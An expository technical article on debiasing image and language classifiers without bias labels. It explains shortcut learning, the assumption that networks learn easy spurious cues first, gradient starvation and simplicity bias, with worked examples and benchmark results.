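# Debiasing without bias labels: the assumption that models learn simple shortcut cues first

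## Biased training data without bias labels

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or pairs of sentences, into classes. If the examples of one class share a feature that does not define the class, such as a background, colour or watermark, the classifier can score well by relying on that feature alone. It then fails on inputs where the feature and the class no longer match. Researchers have studied this failure under names including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but took its answers from its questioners' faces.

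The failure also occurs in real applications. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on each hospital's markings on the image, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. Other networks based their cancer predictions on how a particular laboratory stained its tissue samples.

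Debiasing means training a classifier, or correcting a trained one, so that it uses the property its designers intended rather than a misleading cue. This is easiest when someone has recorded which examples carry the cue. One family of methods works without that record by assuming that a network learns the misleading cue before the intended one. These methods use the mistakes of a deliberately limited network to find the examples where the cue misleads.

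### Terms and a worked example

A cue is any property of an input that helps to predict its label, whether or not the designers want the classifier to use it. The target attribute is the property they do want it to use, such as a digit's shape. A bias attribute agrees with the label in most training examples, but the designers do not want the classifier to use it. The standard example is the digit's colour. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a property $a_b$ as a bias attribute when $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, meaning that knowing $a_b$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the label $y$, and when a rule based on $a_b$ is not among the intended ones.

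Nothing in the data marks one attribute as the target and the other as the bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the correlation between bird and background exists in the world. It is not an accident of data collection, as a photographer's signature on only the waterbird pictures would be. Whether the correlation is misleading depends on the task. If the task is to sort the pictures by habitat, the background is the target and the bird's appearance is the bias.

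A rule that uses only the bias attribute classifies most training examples correctly. These examples are called bias-aligned, and the ones it gets wrong are called bias-conflicting examples, or counterexamples. A bias label records the value of an example's bias attribute. Examples with the same class label and the same bias attribute value form a group, so two classes and two colours make four groups.

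Take 10,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, half of each. Of the zeros, 4,950 are red and 50 are green; of the ones, 4,950 are green and 50 are red. That gives 9,900 aligned images and 100 conflicting ones. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

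One rule uses only colour. A second uses only shape and is right 97% of the time, whatever the colour. A third uses colour, plus memorised labels for the 100 exceptions in the training set.

| Rule | Training accuracy | Unbiased test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape only | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Colour, plus the 100 training exceptions by heart | 100% | 50% | 0% |

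Unbiased test accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the target and bias attributes are uncorrelated, which here has equally many images from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The colour rule misclassifies every green 0 and every red 1, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

If each error adds one unit of loss, the colour rule has a total loss of 100 on the training set and the shape rule 300. Standard training therefore favours the colour rule, although the shape rule scores 47 points higher on the unbiased test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) argues that in language tasks, when a heuristic often gives the correct output, the loss function does little to push a model towards learning anything more general.

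A modest change in weighting is enough to favour the shape rule, though. If the loss on each conflicting image is multiplied by a weight $w$, the colour rule has a total loss of $100w$. The shape rule has a total loss of $297 + 3w$, since it misclassifies 3% of both the aligned and the conflicting images. The shape rule therefore has the lower loss once $w$ exceeds about 3.06. This calculation is simplified, since a real network minimises a smooth loss, can mix cues, and can memorise. But it shows why a method that could find the 100 conflicting images and only increase their weight could help.

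The colour rule also scores 99% on a held-out set drawn in the same way as the training set, so an ordinary accuracy check doesn't reveal the problem. Delzer and Bender note that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. The training set must also contain some counterexamples. If all 10,000 images were aligned, the colour rule would fit them perfectly, and no reweighting could change that. In the *BiasEdit* (2026) experiments on such training sets, existing debiasing methods often did worse than random guessing on bias-conflicting test images. Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that counterexamples exist, and argue that they do in real applications.

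### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets. Colored MNIST tints the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, and the example above is a small version of it. In the version that Nam and colleagues used, each of the ten digits has its own colour, and the share of aligned images varies from 95% to 99.5%. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way from small photographs of ten kinds of object. The target is the kind of object, and the bias attribute is a type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation, that usually accompanies that kind. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if 99.5% are aligned, there are 250 counterexamples, or about 25 for each kind of object.

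Waterbirds is also artificial, but it is made from real photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a typical application would not have such a validation set, which would make choosing training settings harder and noisier.

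CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with a bias that nobody added deliberately. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the bias attribute. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 71,629 and 66,874 training images in the two groups without blond hair, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. The definitions fit this dataset loosely because gender predicts the label well only for men. Men are almost never blond, but women without blond hair outnumber blond women by about three to one. A rule that calls every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on little more than half of the training set.

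The language examples come from MNLI, which has 392,000 sentence pairs for training. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so they wrote HANS, a challenge set in which that heuristic fails half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In MNLI they counted 2,158 pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Together these are well under 1% of the data, so a cue can do harm without appearing in most examples. The four models they tested, of which BERT was the strongest at the time, mostly got less than 10% right where the heuristic fails, while guessing would have given 50%.

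Newer models have the same problem. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of CLIP, a large model of images and text. They used UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and an object beside the car agree with the label in most images. The classifier's accuracy was 81.18% overall but 38.71% on the worst group.

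### How much someone has to know about the bias

Debiasing methods differ in what they need a person to know before training starts. The most demanding ones need a bias label for every training example. The standard method of this kind is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. It replaces the average over all examples with the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

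$$\min_\theta \; \max\{L_1(\theta), \dots, L_m(\theta)\}$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups, and $L_1(\theta)$ to $L_m(\theta)$ are their average training losses. In the digit example, the colour rule has a worst-group loss of 1 and the shape rule one of 0.03, so the ranking of the two rules reverses. But a rule that has memorised the exceptions has zero training loss in every group, which leaves Group DRO nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues observed this with a ResNet-50, a common image network. It fitted the CelebA training set almost perfectly under both standard training and Group DRO, and its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% in both cases. Group DRO helped once a strong penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every training example. Worst-group test accuracy was then 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 37.8% and 21.3% for standard training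 under the same penalty.

Group DRO uses all the bias labels, so it has become the usual benchmark for methods that use none in training. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats it as an oracle that sets the upper bound for such methods. This bound is only a convention, and a method that uses fewer labels can exceed it. A comparison in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 91.4% for Group DRO and 92.9% for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer and needs bias labels only for the validation data. On CelebA, Group DRO is ahead by less than a point.

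Other methods don't need a bias label for each example, but they require someone to know the type of bias. If researchers have established that image classifiers rely on texture, they can generate training images with altered textures. If they suspect that models use word overlap as a shortcut in MNLI, they can build a model that uses only overlap features and train the main model to improve on it. Approximate knowledge of the bias can also help. Sagawa and colleagues hid CelebA's gender labels from Group DRO and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with standard training.

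Labelling the bias in each example takes a lot of work, and so does finding out what type of bias a dataset contains. Liu and colleagues point out that to label online comments for a toxicity classifier, annotators have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Researchers identify the type of bias through careful experiments on classifiers that have already gone wrong, and Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, add that in language tasks they have to repeat the analysis for each new dataset. Automatic labelling does not yet solve the problem. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that clusters maps of the image regions a network relied on, and found that it worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

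A bias that nobody has noticed is a harder problem than one that is expensive to label. Annotators can record the colour of a digit only after someone has told them that colour matters, and the held-out accuracy of 99% gives no one a reason to check. Some recent methods use a language model to propose likely biases from the class names. Mertia and colleagues tested several of these methods on UrbanCars, and one of them, PRISM, reduced worst-group accuracy from 38.71% without debiasing to 3.23%. They argue that this is partly because the object beside the car was pasted in and corresponds to no regularity that a language model could know about. Correct names were not enough either, since naming both true biases by hand raised PRISM's worst-group accuracy only to 17.74%, still below that of the classifier with no debiasing.

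In the remaining setting, the training examples have no bias labels and the bias is unknown. Many of the methods, including *Just Train Twice*, still use a small validation set with bias labels to choose their hyperparameters.

### The two-part scheme and its premises

Methods for this setting commonly train two models. Designers make the auxiliary model rely on the bias and use it only to find or weight examples. The main model is the one they want to use in the end, and its training emphasises the examples the auxiliary model gets wrong. In the digit example, the ideal auxiliary model is the colour rule. Its error set, the training examples it misclassifies, is exactly the 100 conflicting images, so these can be found without anyone having to specify colour. Repeating each of them 99 times would give them the same total weight as the aligned images.

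The methods differ in how they produce the auxiliary model. Nam and colleagues train it alongside the main model with a loss that favours easy examples, Liu and colleagues stop training an ordinary network early, and Utama and colleagues train a copy of the main model on a small random sample. Others use a smaller network or only the lower layers of a large one. The methods also differ in how they use the auxiliary model. Some repeat or reweight the examples it gets wrong. Others use a product of experts, which trains the main model on the sum of its own log-probabilities and the auxiliary model's, so that the main model learns least from examples the auxiliary model gets right with confidence.

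The scheme is still in use. For an experiment on CelebA, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) used an auxiliary network, trained for a single pass over the data, to supply substitute bias labels. The stated reason is that networks tend to learn bias-related features first. *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark for gender bias in speech emotion recognition, has a category for such "biased learners".

The scheme works only if five conditions hold, and each later one can fail even when the earlier ones are met.

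1. The bias is easier to learn than the target. For the digits, the network must find colour easier than shape. Nam and colleagues treat this as the condition for any harm at all: on their account, a bias attribute that is harder to learn than the target leaves the classifier unaffected.

2. Training picks up the easier cue first. There should be a stage at which the network classifies red zeros correctly and green zeros wrongly.

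3. It is possible to make an auxiliary model that holds the bias and little else. An auxiliary model that has also learned something about shape will get some of the 100 conflicting images right, and those images then drop out of its error set.

4. The auxiliary model's errors are mostly counterexamples. Suppose it misses all 100 conflicting images but also 2% of the aligned ones, perhaps because the handwriting is poor or the label is wrong. That adds 198 images, and only a third of the error set is then what the method is looking for.

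5. Emphasis on those errors yields the intended rule. The extra weight has to move the main model towards shape, and not towards colour with the 100 exceptions learned by heart.

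## What makes a cue easy to learn, and why training finds it first

Premise 1 is that the bias is easier to learn than the target, and premise 2 is that training picks up the easier cue first. If "easy" only means "learned first", premise 2 is true by definition and the whole argument depends on premise 1. Both premises become testable once "easy" is defined as something researchers can measure without watching the network train. Researchers use several such definitions and often switch between them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, point out that researchers mean very different things when they call a misleading cue easy.

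### Five meanings of "easy"

A cue may be easy because a network fits it within its first few passes over the data. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they stop training an ordinary network early.

A cue may also be easy to learn because a simple function computes it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure this simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the cue allows. A single threshold on brightness counts as one piece. If dark and bright images belong to one class and medium ones to the other, the boundary needs two pieces.

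The remaining meanings correspond to other ways of building an auxiliary model. Some cues can be learned by a small model that could not learn the target. Others can be learned from a few examples, which is what Utama and colleagues assume when they train on a small random sample. Still others can be predicted by a linear classifier from the activations of a network's early layer alone.

How early a network learns a cue depends on both the cue and the training set, because using a cue that rarely matches the label does little to reduce the training loss. A very small classifier shows how the two factors combine.

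### The order of learning in a linear classifier

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and give each example two inputs. The bias input is $2a$, where $a$ equals $y$ in 95% of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. The target input is $y$ itself, so it always agrees with the label. The multipliers, 2 for the bias and 1 for the target, are the strengths of the two cues. A vivid colour, for instance, changes the pixel values more than a thin pen stroke does. The classifier has one weight for each input:

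$$f(x) = w_b \cdot 2a + w_t \cdot y$$

It predicts $+1$ when the output is positive. Training minimises the logistic loss, $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, by gradient descent from zero weights. The derivative of this loss with respect to the output is $-y\,\sigma(-y f(x))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At zero weights every output is 0 and $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, so every example pushes the output towards its own label with the same force. Averaging over the data gives the direction of the first step:

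$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_b} = \tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.9, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$$

With a small learning rate $\eta$, the weights after one step are $0.9\eta$ for the bias and $0.5\eta$ for the target. The model multiplies each weight by its input to make a prediction, so the strength enters a second time. The bias contributes $1.8\eta$ to the size of the output and the target contributes $0.5\eta$. This is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, or $2^2 \times 0.9$ to $1^2 \times 1$.

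The two contributions add up to $2.3\eta$ in favour of the right label on an aligned example, but on a conflicting example they oppose each other and leave $1.3\eta$ in favour of the wrong one. After a single step, the classifier therefore gets every aligned example right and every conflicting example wrong, which is the stage that premise 2 requires.

With equal strengths the stage never occurs. The contributions then grow in the ratio 0.9 to 1, the target leads, and the classifier is right on every example from the first step. An auxiliary model stopped at that point would have an empty error set. If the strengths are $s_b$ and $s_t$ and the bias agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the bias leads when

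$$s_b^2\,(2p - 1) > s_t^2$$

To be learned first, the bias has to be only about 5% stronger than the target at 95% agreement, but 41% stronger at 75% agreement. A small difference in strength can therefore decide the order when the correlation is close to perfect, as it is in most of the benchmark datasets.

### Gradient starvation

The early lead also slows the learning of the target. Each example pushes on the weights with force $\sigma(-y f(x))$, which shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label. With a learning rate of 0.1, the force from an aligned example falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.06 after 50 steps. The force from a conflicting example rises to 0.75, but only 5% of the examples are conflicting, so the average force pushing the target weight upwards falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

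The classifier gets the counterexamples right only after the target's contribution overtakes the bias's, at roughly 220 steps. Without the bias input, the target's contribution would reach the same size in about 75 steps. The aligned examples still show the target cue just as clearly, but they stop helping the classifier learn it once the bias alone is enough to classify them.

In this toy problem the model eventually relies on the target more than the shortcut, because no other pair of weights fits all the examples. A large network can also memorise the counterexamples one by one. The gradient then shrinks on those as well, possibly before the network relies on the target as much as on the shortcut.

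*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analyses a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, and proves that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a formal theory for the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for classifiers and reduces to the logistic loss when there are two classes.

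They treat a very wide network as a linear function of its weights and split its behaviour into independent directions, which they call features. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$ and, at the end of training, a response $z_j^*$, meaning how much the network's output relies on it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

In words, making feature $i$ stronger leaves the trained network relying less on feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when two features occur in some of the same examples, the stronger one has this effect on the weaker. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and an approximation that holds when the overlap is small. The features are directions computed from the network and the data, and they need not correspond to properties such as colour or shape.

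The simplest experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues uses points in a plane, arranged so that the classes form two interlocking curves. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

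They also trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in one part of the training set, 80% in the other part, and only 10% in the test set. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training set and 23.7% on the test set. A network trained on grey versions of the same images reached 73.0% on the test set. These figures are weaker evidence for starvation than they look, because a quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong. Even a network that recognised every digit would match only 75% of the labels, so colour was the better predictor in training, and any method that fits the training data well would favour it.

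A remedy called spectral decoupling gives a more direct test. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \hat y \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the network's output for example $i$. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already classifies correctly continue to contribute to the gradient. If starvation is the problem, the penalised network should learn shape as well as colour, and it did. On blank images with only the misleading colour, the standard and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. With the digits visible too, the standard network scored 23.9% and the penalised one 67.2%.

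On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while Group DRO, which uses the bias labels, reached 87.78%. The variant had four settings to tune, and the researchers tuned every method for Colored MNIST on the test environment. The results are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how well the remedy would work on a bias nobody has noticed.

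How much a bias slows learning of the target depends on which examples contain it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) removed a small fraction of the training examples with the misleading cue, choosing those whose target was hard to recognise, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly. This fits the starvation account, since the bias helps a network most on these examples.

### A theorem from June 2026

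The calculation for two weights extends to wide networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves that, under a certain condition, a network's early losses separate aligned from conflicting examples.

In their data model each example has a label $y$ and a hidden bias attribute $a$, both $+1$ or $-1$, and $a$ equals $y$ in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. The input has one part for the target and another for the bias. The network's output is the sum of two subnetworks, one for each part, which share no weights. The network is infinitely wide, and in that limit a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes its training. The kernel $K(x_j, x_i)$ measures how much a training step on example $i$ changes the output on example $j$. Fazla and Hashemi assume that it has a very plain form:

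$$K(x_j, x_i) = \beta^c\, y_j y_i + \beta^s\, a_j a_i$$

Here $\beta^c$ is the strength of the target, which they call the core feature, and $\beta^s$ that of the bias, the spurious feature. Training on one example thus helps every other example with the same label and, separately, every example with the same bias attribute. Starting from outputs that are zero on average, the target's contribution grows at the rate $\beta^c/2$ and the bias's at $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1)/2$. The theorem's condition is that the bias grows faster:

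$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

If it holds, there is a time $T'$ before which every aligned example has a positive expected margin and a loss below $\log 2$, while every conflicting example has a negative expected margin and a loss above $\log 2$. The margin is the output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the network is right, and $\log 2$ is the loss when the output is zero. A threshold on the early loss would then separate the aligned examples from the conflicting ones perfectly.

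The strengths in this condition are the squares of the input strengths used above. In the two-weight classifier the kernel values are 4 and 1, so the condition becomes $4 \times 0.9 > 1$. Fazla and Hashemi check the theorem on a toy dataset of the same form, but they use $\beta$ for the unsquared input strength while keeping the condition unchanged. The two versions can disagree. With a bias of strength 1.2, a target of strength 1 and 90% agreement, the squared product is 1.15, which implies that the bias leads, but the unsquared product is 0.96, which implies that it does not.

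Two extensions of the theorem matter more for debiasing than the basic version, because they describe counterexamples that an early error set would miss. In one, each example has its own strengths $\beta_k^c$ and $\beta_k^s$. The loss on a conflicting example $k$ then rises at the start only if

$$\beta_k^s\, S_{sc} > \beta_k^c\, S_{cc}$$

where $S_{cc}$ is the sum of the target strengths over the training set, and $S_{sc}$ is the sum of the bias strengths over aligned examples minus the sum over conflicting ones. These individual strengths are on the same scale as the input strengths of the two-weight classifier, so its values of 2 and 1 give averages of 1.8 for the bias and 1 for the target. A counterexample whose colour has a strength of only 0.5, perhaps because the tint is pale, gives $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$ against 1. Its loss falls from the start, and it never enters the error set.

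The other extension allows several biases at once. At the start of training, the loss on an example rises only if the biases that point to the wrong label are stronger than the combined effect of the target and the biases that point to the right label. Suppose two biases are equally strong, such as the background and the object beside the car in UrbanCars. If only one of them points to the wrong label, they cancel out and the target determines the prediction. The network therefore gets that image right early, and an auxiliary model of this kind would find only the images in which both cues mislead.

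The assumptions are restrictive. Real networks have finite width and process both cues with shared weights, and real images contain much besides one target and one bias. The result is about the average over random starting weights, but the networks in Fazla and Hashemi's experiments start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The theorem also guarantees only that $T'$ is greater than zero, while stopping an auxiliary model at the right moment would require knowing how long the interval lasts.

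The experiments support part of this explanation. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its average output for landbirds on land when given the whole image, only the bird, or only the background. The output for the background alone settled much faster than the output for the bird alone.

They also ranked the training examples by how far an earlier network's predictions were from the labels after a tenth of its training, then trained classifiers on different tenths of the ranking. On Waterbirds, the tenth with the largest errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.13% and the tenth with the smallest gave 39.88%. On Colored MNIST the figures were 52.67% and 0%. But on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the tenth with the largest errors did worse, at 35.19% against 53.47%. When each classifier was trained on a fifth of the data, the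 largest errors gave the better result again, at 77.55% against 52.78%. One possible reason for the reversal is that some images with the very largest errors are hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the background.

### Four cues that pull the meanings apart

The growth rule explains when a network fits a cue early, so it helps to separate the five meanings of "easy". Four invented cues are enough to tell any two of these meanings apart.

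| Cue | Fitted early | Simple function | Small model | Few examples | Lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faint stripe that always agrees with the label | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A score that adds up separate weights for 100,000 words | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A vivid colour that agrees with the label 55% of the time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Five alternating bands of brightness | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

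The faint stripe has an input strength of 0.1 and competes with a target of strength 1. Its contribution starts to grow at a hundredth of the target's rate, so a network fits it late. The stripe is easy in every other sense, because a single weight can express it, a handful of examples are enough to reveal it, and it is present in the input itself.

The word score is linear in the word counts, so a linear classifier can compute it directly from the input, and by Shah and colleagues' measure it is as simple as a cue can be. But if the weights follow no pattern, a model must learn 100,000 of them, which takes a comparable number of texts. Most words occur in few texts, so their weights also grow slowly during training.

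The vivid colour has a strength of 10, so its contribution grows $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ times as fast as that of a perfectly reliable target of strength 1. An auxiliary model trained briefly on a large dataset would therefore pick it up. A model trained on 20 examples could easily miss it, because the colour would agree with the label in about 11 of them, where chance would give about 10. An agreement of 55% is two standard errors above chance only once there are around 400 examples.

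A rule that alternates between two labels over five bands of brightness needs four boundaries, and a network usually fits it later than a single threshold. It is the one case where a complicated function can still be read from a lower layer. A few hidden units that switch on at different brightness levels can compute it, so a linear classifier can read the label from the first layer that contains them. A few dozen examples are enough to locate the bands.

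Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical example of two functions that look equally complex but take very different times to learn. Both take $d$ inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. A parity function multiplies all the inputs together, so its value depends on whether the number of $-1$s is even or odd. A staircase function adds up the products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, up to the product of all $d$ inputs, and takes the sign of the sum. Although the staircase has the longer formula and includes the parity as its last term, the time to learn it by gradient descent grows polynomially with $d$, while the time to learn parity grows exponentially. Learning the staircase's short products already improves a model's predictions, so training can build on them, whereas predictions of parity don't improve until the model combines all the inputs.

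For this reason, Qiu and colleagues define a function's complexity by how long gradient training takes to learn it. This predicts the order of learning better than formula length does, but it brings back some of the circularity, since one has to train a network to find out how complex a cue is. They reduce this circularity by measuring each function on its own before combining two of them.

In their experiments with combined functions, simpler biases and stronger correlations slowed the learning of the target. Even a bias almost as complex as the target delayed it noticeably. The effect of the correlation stayed small up to a threshold and then rose sharply. They suggest that the bias's initial gradient exceeds the target's only above a certain level of correlation, as in the linear classifier. They also found that networks can learn both cues during the same period, in which case there is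 no stage when the network learns only the bias.

### How extreme the preference for simple cues can be

Researchers first proposed simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions, as a helpful property that explains why large networks generalise instead of memorising. Shah and colleagues cite Arpit and colleagues (2017) and Kalimeris, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019), among others, for this idea. On this view, training starts with simple functions and moves to complex ones only as needed. Shah and colleagues asked what happens when a simple function is available but a more complex one would be better.

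They built datasets from coordinates of known complexity. On a linear coordinate, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. On a slab coordinate, the classes alternate along the line, as in the bands of brightness above, so five slabs need four boundaries. One dataset had 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five slabs each, and any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label.

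Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks' ranking of the examples to chance (a score of 0.5, where 1.0 is perfect), while shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left the score at 1.0. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units used none of the complex coordinates even when there were 249 of them and only one simple one. Networks trained without the linear coordinate did learn the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

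Shah and colleagues study a simplified dataset with one linear and one three-slab coordinate. They prove that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely on the linear coordinate alone within a fixed number of steps. The linear calculation suggests why. On the three-slab coordinate, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so the coordinate's average is zero for both classes. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights therefore has no initial gradient on that coordinate. The weight on the linear coordinate grows from the first step, and soon there is little gradient left for learning anything else.

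The effect appears in images too. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that both halves of each image indicated the label. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, relied only on the digit. Replacing the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

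In these datasets the simple and complex cues never disagree, so a network can fit every example with the simple cue alone. Another dataset, closer to the debiasing problem, has a linear coordinate that predicts the label with at most 95% accuracy and a set of seven-slab coordinates that each predict it perfectly. The networks Shah and colleagues trained on it scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

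The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, well above what is possible using the linear coordinate alone. They had evidently memorised most of the exceptions without learning the slabs. If a main model did the same, premise 5 would be false.

It remains uncertain how far such results carry over to natural data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, so the experiments relied on partly artificial datasets where features are easy to define. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real misleading cues are simple.

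The preference is also less absolute when data are plentiful. Qiu and colleagues gave their networks a constant supply of new examples, so memorising was no use. Even when the bias agreed with the label 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the target perfectly, though the bias greatly delayed this. On a fixed training set the delay does more damage, because a network can fit every example before it has learned the target.

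### Which of several cues a network prefers

Networks favour simple cues, but we still need a way to tell which real cues are simpler. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this in untrained networks with random weights. They generated 100,000 images of objects that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They passed such images through the networks and trained a linear classifier to predict each property from the activations.

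Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The linear classifier read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image network. Colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order for ResNet-50.

The order predicted what trained networks would learn. When colour and shape both determined the label, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture both determined the label, the network favoured shape over texture.

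A measurement on an untrained network takes little compute, and because it doesn't presuppose the outcome of training, it answers the circularity problem better than most definitions of "easy". However, Hermann and Lampinen used the upper layers of random networks, whereas the debiasing methods that rely on shallow layers use the lower layers of networks trained on other data, so their measurement doesn't show how readable a cue is from a network's lower layers.

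Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would prefer an easier cue to a more reliable one. Each input had 32 binary digits. Half of them carried a cue that a linear rule could extract, and the other half carried a cue that required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The harder cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easier cue's agreement was varied between 50% and 100%. When the easier cue's agreement was low, the network relied on the harder cue. At 80% agreement, the network already preferred the easier cue, although the harder one was still more reliable.

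The training set had only 256 examples. The network may have relied on the linear cue because it could fit that cue sooner, or because 256 examples were enough to learn it but too few to learn the exclusive-or. The experiment doesn't show which sense of "easy" explains the result.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca and colleagues (2021) trained a plain feed-forward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer on data in which several cues each matched the label perfectly. They then tested which cue the predictions followed when the cues disagreed. Although the architectures differ greatly, all three showed a consistent order of preference. On DSprites, which contains simple synthetic shapes, colour was a strong cue. On UTKFace, which contains photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues connect the preference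 for ethnicity with the preference for colour, since the networks could use skin colour as part of the ethnicity cue.

This order does not necessarily hold for other data. Hermann and Lampinen found that their networks favoured shape over texture, but they cite earlier work in which standard networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture. In Hermann and Lampinen's generated images, each texture was a fine pattern applied to a clear outline. In photographs, an object's outline is often cluttered or partly hidden, while its surface fills much of the picture. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) builds on their design with simpler shapes and textures. It lists a feature's position and the order in which a network learns it as influences besides complexity.

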